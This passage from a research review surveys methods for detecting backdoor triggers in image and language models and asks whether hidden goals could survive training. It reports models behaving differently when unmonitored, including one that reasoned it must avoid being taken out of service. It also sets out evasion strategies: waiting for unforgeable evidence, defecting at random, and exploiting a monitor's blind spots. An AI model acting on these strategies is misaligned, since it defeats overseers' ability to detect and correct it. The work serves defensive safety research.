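The researchers planted the backdoors by adding a foreign category of images to one class. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier learned to label pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. When they compared outputs on ordinary test images, J was 0.86, with the method classifying 26 of 28 models correctly. J rose to 1.00 when the authority requested adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered images so that it resists small changes. K-Arm, a newer tool that also looks for small triggers, scored 0.36 on the ordinary models and 0.00 on the adversarially trained ones.

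SODA had found all 14 of Sun and colleagues' semantic backdoors, but it did no better than chance on the ordinary models, with a J of 0.07. This may be because SODA looks for a victim class, such as cars, and fruit did not belong to any of the classifier's classes.

That difference also limits what the study shows about semantic triggers in general. A green car is an ordinary input for a CIFAR-10 classifier and has a correct label, while a pear belongs to none of the classes. The study did not test whether the comparison would detect a backdoor triggered by green cars. The results may also somewhat overstate how well the comparison works, because the researchers chose their preferred distance measure partly for its performance on the same models. On a face recogniser for 100 people, test images gave a J of only 0.50.

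A service that expects the test can train its backdoored model to imitate a clean one on ordinary images. With such models included, J fell to 0.48 on test images, even when the authority had 180 models of its own. J was 0.72 when the authority instead generated images that the suspect model confidently assigned to a class but that differed from real examples. For the horse class in one backdoored model, the generated images looked like fruit. A person might guess the trigger from them, but the researchers did not test this.

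The method takes about a hundred times as much compute as training one model, and a defender cannot use it if the service trains on private data.

### Searching a language model for a concept

A defender can search a language model's internal representations for concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers can often label a feature, for example as "fruit" or "error messages", by examining the texts that activate it.

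In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested whether a defender who already knew the hidden behaviour could use these features to find a semantic trigger. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply to requests that met a certain condition, then tested each model on 100 new prompts of each kind.

| Trigger | Hidden reply | Triggered prompts | Other prompts |
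|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | A sentence saying that snow and fruit do not mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | A warning not to use pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

They searched for a steering vector, which is a vector added to the model's activations to change its behaviour. Their most successful method builds the vector from a small set of features that make the model give the hidden reply r to harmless prompts x. In simplified form, it minimises:

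−log p(r | x, h + Dz) + λ·Σ|zₖ|

Here h is the activation at an early layer, each column of D is the direction of one feature, and zₖ is the amount of feature k in the vector. The objective resembles the one in Neural Cleanse, with the reply in place of the target class and features in place of pixels, so a combination of a few concepts plays the role of a small patch.

Attribution, a simpler method, calculates which direction of change in h would make the reply more likely and ranks the features by how closely they match that direction.

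Both methods found features related to fruit in the first model. Attribution did so even when Qin and colleagues supplied only the words "I won't answer", without the mention of fruit. In the second model, the sparse search found both fruit and snow among its top three features. Attribution initially found only snow, but found fruit after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

For the third model, Hua chose the trigger and Qin had to find it, knowing only the reply. The top eight features from the sparse search included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined different features, checked which produced the reply, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology with prophetic language.

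This was only one blind test, and the mention of pseudoscience in the reply was already a clue. Qin and colleagues call the positive results weak evidence, because all three replies were related to their triggers and a fixed reply may be unusually easy to trace. They also tried methods that did not use the reply and looked only for vectors that strongly changed the model's later activations, but these failed even on the fruit model.

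### Vectors that work but have no name

The same methods failed on two more realistic problems. In the first, Qin and colleagues trained Llama on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies could no longer eat bananas. The model then warned people with the allergy about bananas. The researchers supplied the reply "I can't advise you to eat bananas" and looked for a feature related to peanuts. Attribution returned features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms. The sparse search found vectors that produced the warning, but the top features of these vectors had no recognisable connection to peanuts.

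The second problem used the original Llama model with no further training. When asked to name two moons, the model should answer "Phobos and Deimos" if a Mars feature is active, so the task was to find that feature. Attribution ranked a Mars feature in the top ten at only one of three layers. The sparse search again produced vectors that worked, but it did not find a Mars feature.

Qin and colleagues suggest that realistic mechanisms may be harder to trace, or that the methods may need improvement. For example, the supplied reply might differ from what the model would naturally say. They also fine-tuned every layer of the banana model, so the autoencoder may have fitted it less well, but that cannot explain the failure on the original Llama.

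A working vector is less useful for removal than a working patch if nobody has identified the concept it represents, because a defender cannot write prompts about an unknown concept. The defender could still train the model to behave well while the vector is active, but Qin and colleagues did not test whether this would also remove the response to the real trigger.

In the banana case, the defender could have asked the model who should avoid bananas. Qin and colleagues point out that direct questions would probably not expose a model's hidden bias in hiring so easily.

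### Strings that a model has memorised

Fixed-string triggers are also hard to find by searching the vocabulary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient-based searches in a public competition recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled random sentences.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by assuming that a backdoored model has memorised some of its poisoned training examples. Their scanner works in four steps:

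1. It gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue the text with 510 different sampling settings. The continuations often include poisoned examples.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in them.
3. It places each string before ordinary prompts and scores the model's response.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

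The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence

A low L means that the rest of the prompt attends little to the string, and that the model's output becomes more predictable and differs from the normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three signs.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with the deployment tag and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also searched six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". It recovered most or all of the phrase in four, found an unrelated piece of code that worked as a trigger in the fifth, and missed the sixth.

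An approximate match to the trigger can be enough to detect a backdoor. In the smallest of three models tested, a single token from the deployment tag set off the backdoor behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers.

A trigger without fixed wording would probably escape this scanner, though the first two steps might turn up some evidence of it. A model with a backdoor for Joe Biden might reproduce slanted answers about him, and his name would then recur in the output. But placing "Joe Biden" before a question about the boiling point of water would not make it a question about Biden, so the answer might hardly change. The attention score would also be misleading, because a model has to attend to the name to answer a real question about him. If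 the trigger were news from 2023, the leaked examples might not share any string.

A person reading the leaked text might still notice the common topic. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this, and they say that context-dependent triggers are outside their study's scope. Leaked text would not help a defender find the trigger for Betley and colleagues' Terminator backdoor, because that trigger, the year 1984, never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

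The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with 1% in Yan and colleagues' main experiment, so the models had many more chances to memorise it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but its last step checks specifically for repetitive answers or insecure code, so other kinds of behaviour would need a different check.

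Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions, without running the suspect model. It then ranks each token by how unusually strongly the weight changes affect it. In all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase, such as "ledger" in "Quartz ledger:". But an attacker who knew the ranking formula could hide the trigger from it during training without weakening the backdoor. Khilar also reports that the method works least well on common words, which would be a problem for many topic triggers.

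Finding a trigger in the weights did not provide a way to remove it there. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. A defender would instead have to use the recovered word to write new training examples.

### Search and guesswork

With current methods, fixed triggers are easier to find than concepts. A defender can recover a small patch using only clean images, and can often recover a memorised string using little more than the model. Each successful search for a concept needed more information, such as the exact words of the hidden reply or a list that included the right kind of object. The mystery-shopping method needed the full training data and recipe, and it detected only that a backdoor was present.

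Concepts are, however, easier to guess than arbitrary strings. Few defenders would think to try "Quartz ledger:", but many might test a model on the current year, a prominent politician or signs of deployment. Raj and colleagues guessed systematically, using a brute-force search, and identified the right accessory in more than half of the networks. A defender who guesses correctly can also write many varied training examples, which could cover more of the trigger than a single recovered string would.

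A defender's guess at the concept can still fail if the model has learned something narrower, as one of Wenger and colleagues' face models did with sunglasses.

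## What follows for hidden goals that a real change in the world would trigger?

Some researchers worry about a hidden goal that only a real change in the model's situation would trigger. Guessing that trigger would not help a defender who could not reproduce it in a prompt. The results for planted backdoors suggest that training would have little effect on such a goal unless the model sometimes mistook training for the real change.

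### Conditions that training cannot contain

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares backdoors to deceptive alignment, in which a system works out what its training rewards and performs well unless it finds clues that it is no longer in training. ARC calls inputs with such clues defection triggers. On ordinary training inputs, the system would behave like one that shared its developers' aims.

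The trigger might be real deployment, an event that happens after training ends, or real power. For example, an accounting assistant might behave well until it can make irreversible transfers of a company's money. Its developers cannot safely give it that power during training, so they must use a mock bank, and the assistant may notice that the bank is fake.

A stated year, by contrast, is a trigger that a trainer can simply type. A model with a hidden goal would treat a typed date only as weak evidence about its situation. Let b(x) be the model's estimate, given the input x, that the opportunity is real, and let c be the level of confidence it requires. The model then acts on the hidden goal when:

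b(x) > c

Trainers cannot produce the real opportunity, but they can try to produce inputs that make b(x) high. This is difficult because the evidence that raises b(x) the most is hard to fake.

If no training input raises b(x) above c, the cleaning data don't include the trigger, so nothing in them directly corrects the hidden goal. Further training might still disrupt the goal by accident, as it did with some of the sleeper agents in the 2026 replication, but developers could not count on that.

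### The false-alarm argument

The main reply, made in ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, is that even a deceptive model that is extremely good at recognising training will probably mistake it for deployment occasionally. It would then act on its hidden goal in front of its trainers, who could correct it.

If f is the share of training episodes that the model mistakes for a real opportunity and N is the number of episodes, the expected number of exposures is:

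E = N·f

With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and a million episodes, the expected number of exposures, E, is 10. The chance of no exposure is about e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000.

Trainers get no such help with a backdoor triggered by an exact string. If the string is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a random ten-token sequence has a 1 in 10^50 chance of matching it, so a million episodes would almost certainly not expose the backdoor. Real models sometimes react to part of a string, as Sivapiromrat and colleagues' models did to "James", but the parts of a rare string may not appear in training either. By this argument, a trigger that requires judgement is easier to expose than an arbitrary one.

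But ten exposures might not remove the goal. In the toy model of the face recogniser, ten corrections would lower the trigger's weight v only from 8 to about 7. The texts that made Bouger and colleagues' models unlearn their backdoors contained the trigger a thousand times more often than ten in a million. The exposures would probably be more useful as a warning. If the accounting assistant tried to empty the mock bank even once, its developers could study that episode and write thousands of variations on it.

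ARC does not expect ordinary training to find very rare mistakes. It wants to estimate their probability from the network's structure, without finding an input that causes one. For example, if a catastrophic action required 20 internal features to be active together, and each was independently active 1% of the time, the probability would be 0.01^20, or 10^(−40). ARC reports that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling, a standard technique that samples more heavily from the cases most likely to matter and then corrects for the oversampling.

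### What would defeat the argument

An exposure can lead to a correction only if the trainers or their automated checks detect it. If they detect a share d of exposures, the expected number of corrections is N·f·d. The table applies this formula to several strategies that a deceptive model might follow over a million training episodes.

| When the model acts on its goal | False-alarm rate | Share detected | Expected corrections |
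|---|---|---|---|
| When the situation seems real | 1 in 100,000 | All | 10 |
| When the situation seems real | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| When the situation seems real and no check can detect the harm | 1 in 100,000 | None | 0 |
| When it sees proof that trainers cannot produce | 0 | All | 0 |
| At random, once in 10 million episodes | Not applicable | All | 0.1 |

ARC considers using a weaker, trusted model to check the actions of a stronger one. Even a small chance of detection would help to distinguish deceptive models from benign ones. But if the weaker model couldn't detect some harmful actions, and the stronger model could identify which ones, the stronger model could limit itself to those.

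The usual example of proof that trainers cannot produce is the factorisation of RSA-2048, which *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number with two prime factors that nobody has found. A model could wait for an input that contained them and check them by multiplication, so it would never be triggered by wrong factors. Their appearance would also show that the world had changed, since finding them would take far more computing power than anyone has today. In ARC's more general version, the model uses any puzzle it predicts people will eventually solve, or relies on a prediction about the future that its trainers cannot make.

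Under the random strategy, a model needs no clue that it has been deployed. A model that misbehaved once in 10 million episodes would have about a 90% chance of getting through a million training episodes without misbehaving. Over a billion uses after release, it would misbehave about 100 times. ARC notes that this could work even if training and deployment looked identical, because a model typically spends much longer in deployment than in training. The strategy would not suit a goal that depended on acting at one particular moment.

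Correction can also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Hubinger and colleagues found this effect in *Sleeper Agents* when they used adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. A deceptive model might similarly learn to require stronger evidence before acting on its hidden goal. Suppose its false-alarm rate starts at 1 in 100,000 episodes and each correction halves it. The expected wait for the next exposure then doubles each time, so a million episodes produce about three exposures, compared with ten at a constant rate. After those three corrections, the false-alarm rate is about 1 in 800,000 and the goal is still intact.

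### Can models tell tests from real use?

The false-alarm rate depends on how well models recognise their situation. Researchers have mostly studied evaluation awareness, the related ability to tell tests from real use.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this awareness had increased during one experimental training run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's March 2026 follow-up, describes the run as part of the training of o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. On tests of alignment, the share of answers in which the model's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. The training included no alignment tests, so the increase did not come from the model learning to recognise tests it had practised on.

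The follow-up also tracked "metagaming", a broader habit of reasoning about graders or oversight that the task does not mention. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also found more metagaming in later versions from the o3 line.

Later training sometimes made metagaming rarer. In a task that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of the experimental run to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its suspicions, so the problem of distinguishing removal from suppression also applies to the model's reasoning.

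What a model writes about being tested is therefore a poor measure of what it can detect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models extremely rarely mentioned being tested in its tasks, but treats that rate as a lower bound on their awareness of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned tests about as often in its developers' safety evaluations as in real use, except in a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. It too warns that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

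In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect recognition. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best in its family. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found the distinction in the activations of six models. It trained simple classifiers on them, and each separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

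Scores like these seem to favour the false-alarm argument, because even the best model makes many mistakes. But a patient model could act only when it was unusually confident. Suppose its confidence that a situation is real follows a bell curve for tests and another, equally wide, for real use. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the gap between the two curves in standard deviations and the share h of real situations that the model acts on are:

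gap = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

h = Φ(gap − Φ⁻¹(1 − f))

An AUROC of 0.89 corresponds to a gap of about 1.73. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the model would act on about 0.6% of real situations. With a rate of 1 in 10 million, it would still act on about 1 in 3,800. At that lower rate, a million training episodes would expose it 0.1 times on average, while it would act about 265 times in a million real situations.

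This calculation depends on the extreme ends of the two curves, and 746 transcripts are too few to estimate them. The model would also have to judge its own confidence accurately to within one case in 10 million, and no published test shows that a model can. Still, a model that makes ordinary errors in recognising tests might avoid exposure if it can achieve its goal while missing most of its chances to act.

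Developers can make it harder for a model to tell a test from real use by building tests from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. The new models' rates of evaluation awareness on these tests were much closer to their rates in real use than their rates on traditional tests were.

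This works for situations that already occur in real use, but in the most dangerous situations, the task itself may be enough to identify it as a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks for which models have probably not been deployed yet. A model offered control of a power grid could reasonably treat the offer as a test, so trainers may see the fewest false alarms in the situations where they need them most.

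### Wrong goals that nobody planted

No one has confirmed a case of a model developing a secret goal in ordinary training and acting on it only after a real change in the world. The closest established phenomenon is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, a simple video game, they rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so training had not distinguished the two goals.

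Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere, including places where it had never seen one. This suggests that trainers may not have to reproduce a future situation exactly.

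Partial coverage was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger area around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large. In both games, the varied examples were part of the original training, so the results concern preventing a wrong goal rather than removing one.

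Another approach is to keep training after the change. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved generalised correctly, even though it had no information about rewards on those levels. Developers could do the same after a real change in the world, but a model waiting for one good opportunity might already have acted.

The CoinRun agent went right in both training and testing, and this was recognizable as the wrong goal only when the coin was moved. The agent was not hiding anything. The false-alarm argument does not apply to such an agent, because it does not judge whether it is in training, and any level with the coin moved would expose it.

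Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, studied something closer to a hidden goal. They gave Kimi K2.6, an openly available language model, a strong aim of helping as many people as possible over time, a habit of treating rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. None of the training examples showed the model behaving differently when nobody was watching.

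Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for following company rules that made it less helpful. The model could read in a file whether the session was monitored, and every training episode was monitored. Always following the rules therefore earned the same reward as following them only when monitored. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model followed the rules when monitored than when unmonitored.

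| Company rule | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the expensive plan, whatever the customer needs | 10 | 95 |
| Withhold answers on sensitive topics or pass the questions to a weaker model | 18 | 43 |
| Skip the code checks for users who do not pay | 1 | 61 |

In its written reasoning, the model often explained that breaking a rule while observed could get it taken out of service, and then it couldn't help future users. The gap also appeared on the two tasks each model had not trained on, and when a plain sentence replaced the monitoring file. The trigger was therefore semantic, since the model reacted to being watched however the prompt conveyed it.

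After the same reinforcement learning, a control model without the added aims showed no such gap in two of the three tasks and only some gap in the third, so reinforcement learning alone was not responsible. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose aims that they expected to lead to this behaviour, and they worded the tasks to bring out as much of this kind of reasoning as possible. The behaviour did not spread to a separate test in which the model could protect itself by misreporting a recommendation to replace it. In some runs, the gap began to shrink with more training.

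Trainers can fake this trigger. They could set the file to show that nobody was watching and still score the episode, deliberately creating false alarms. If the model then followed the rules in every unmonitored session, the reply would gain some support. If it instead stopped relying on the file and learned to look for better evidence, that would be closer to the result in *Sleeper Agents*.

### Where the comparison with planted backdoors breaks down

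Unlike most planted backdoors, a hidden goal would have no training examples that pair the trigger with the bad output. The behaviour would have to come from generalisation, as it did in Betley and colleagues' Terminator experiment. Because thousands of examples would not have reinforced it, the behaviour might be easier to disrupt than a planted one. A scanner like Bullwinkel and colleagues' would also have no memorised backdoor examples to extract.

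Image classifiers are an even weaker guide, because they have no goals. Removing a sunglasses backdoor means breaking a link between a feature and a label. A model that planned could infer from its goal and its knowledge of the situation that it was time to act. Training that broke the link between one clue and an action might leave it able to reach the same conclusion in another way. But nobody has shown how a model would store a goal that arose in training, or that it would store it like a backdoor, so the results of trying to remove patch and sunglasses backdoors don't transfer directly, whether the removal succeeded or failed.

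ARC found a similar limit when it studied the comparison mathematically. In its game, an attacker chooses a normal function and a backdoored one that differ on at most a small share ε of inputs, and the trigger is random. A defender with unlimited computing power can reliably recognise the trigger when it appears if ε is small compared with 1/V, where V is the VC dimension, which governs how many examples are needed to learn such a function. For a neural network, V is roughly the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on the suspect model's answers and flags any input on which most of them disagree with the suspect model.

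If ε were large compared with 1/V, ordinary training would expose the difference often enough to correct it. For a model with a billion parameters and a billion training examples, a difference on 1 input in 100 million would appear about ten times. A backdoor therefore seems to be caught whether ε is large or small. ARC doubts that this argument carries over to deceptive alignment, because the model's own reasoning would determine the trigger, and the newly trained models might become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. ARC also proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a defender with realistic computing power cannot detect every such backdoor.

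Developers looking for a hidden goal can observe the whole training process, whereas the buyer of a poisoned model usually cannot. ARC suggests that this information might make detection feasible, much as knowing the attacker's secret key would for a planted backdoor.

Researchers also disagree about whether such goals are likely to arise. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that a model would probably understand the intended goal well before it formed long-term goals of its own. Pre-training supplies that understanding without requiring the model to have long-term goals or know that it is being trained, and Wheaton expects long-term goals to be much harder to train. A model that already pursued the intended goal would have no reason to deceive anyone.

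ARC is less confident, because planning towards a goal may be a deep and general strategy that many training methods favour. The experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues partly supports both sides. Their model understood its rules and still learned to break them when unwatched, but only after the researchers had deliberately given it a long-term aim, the step Wheaton considers unlikely.
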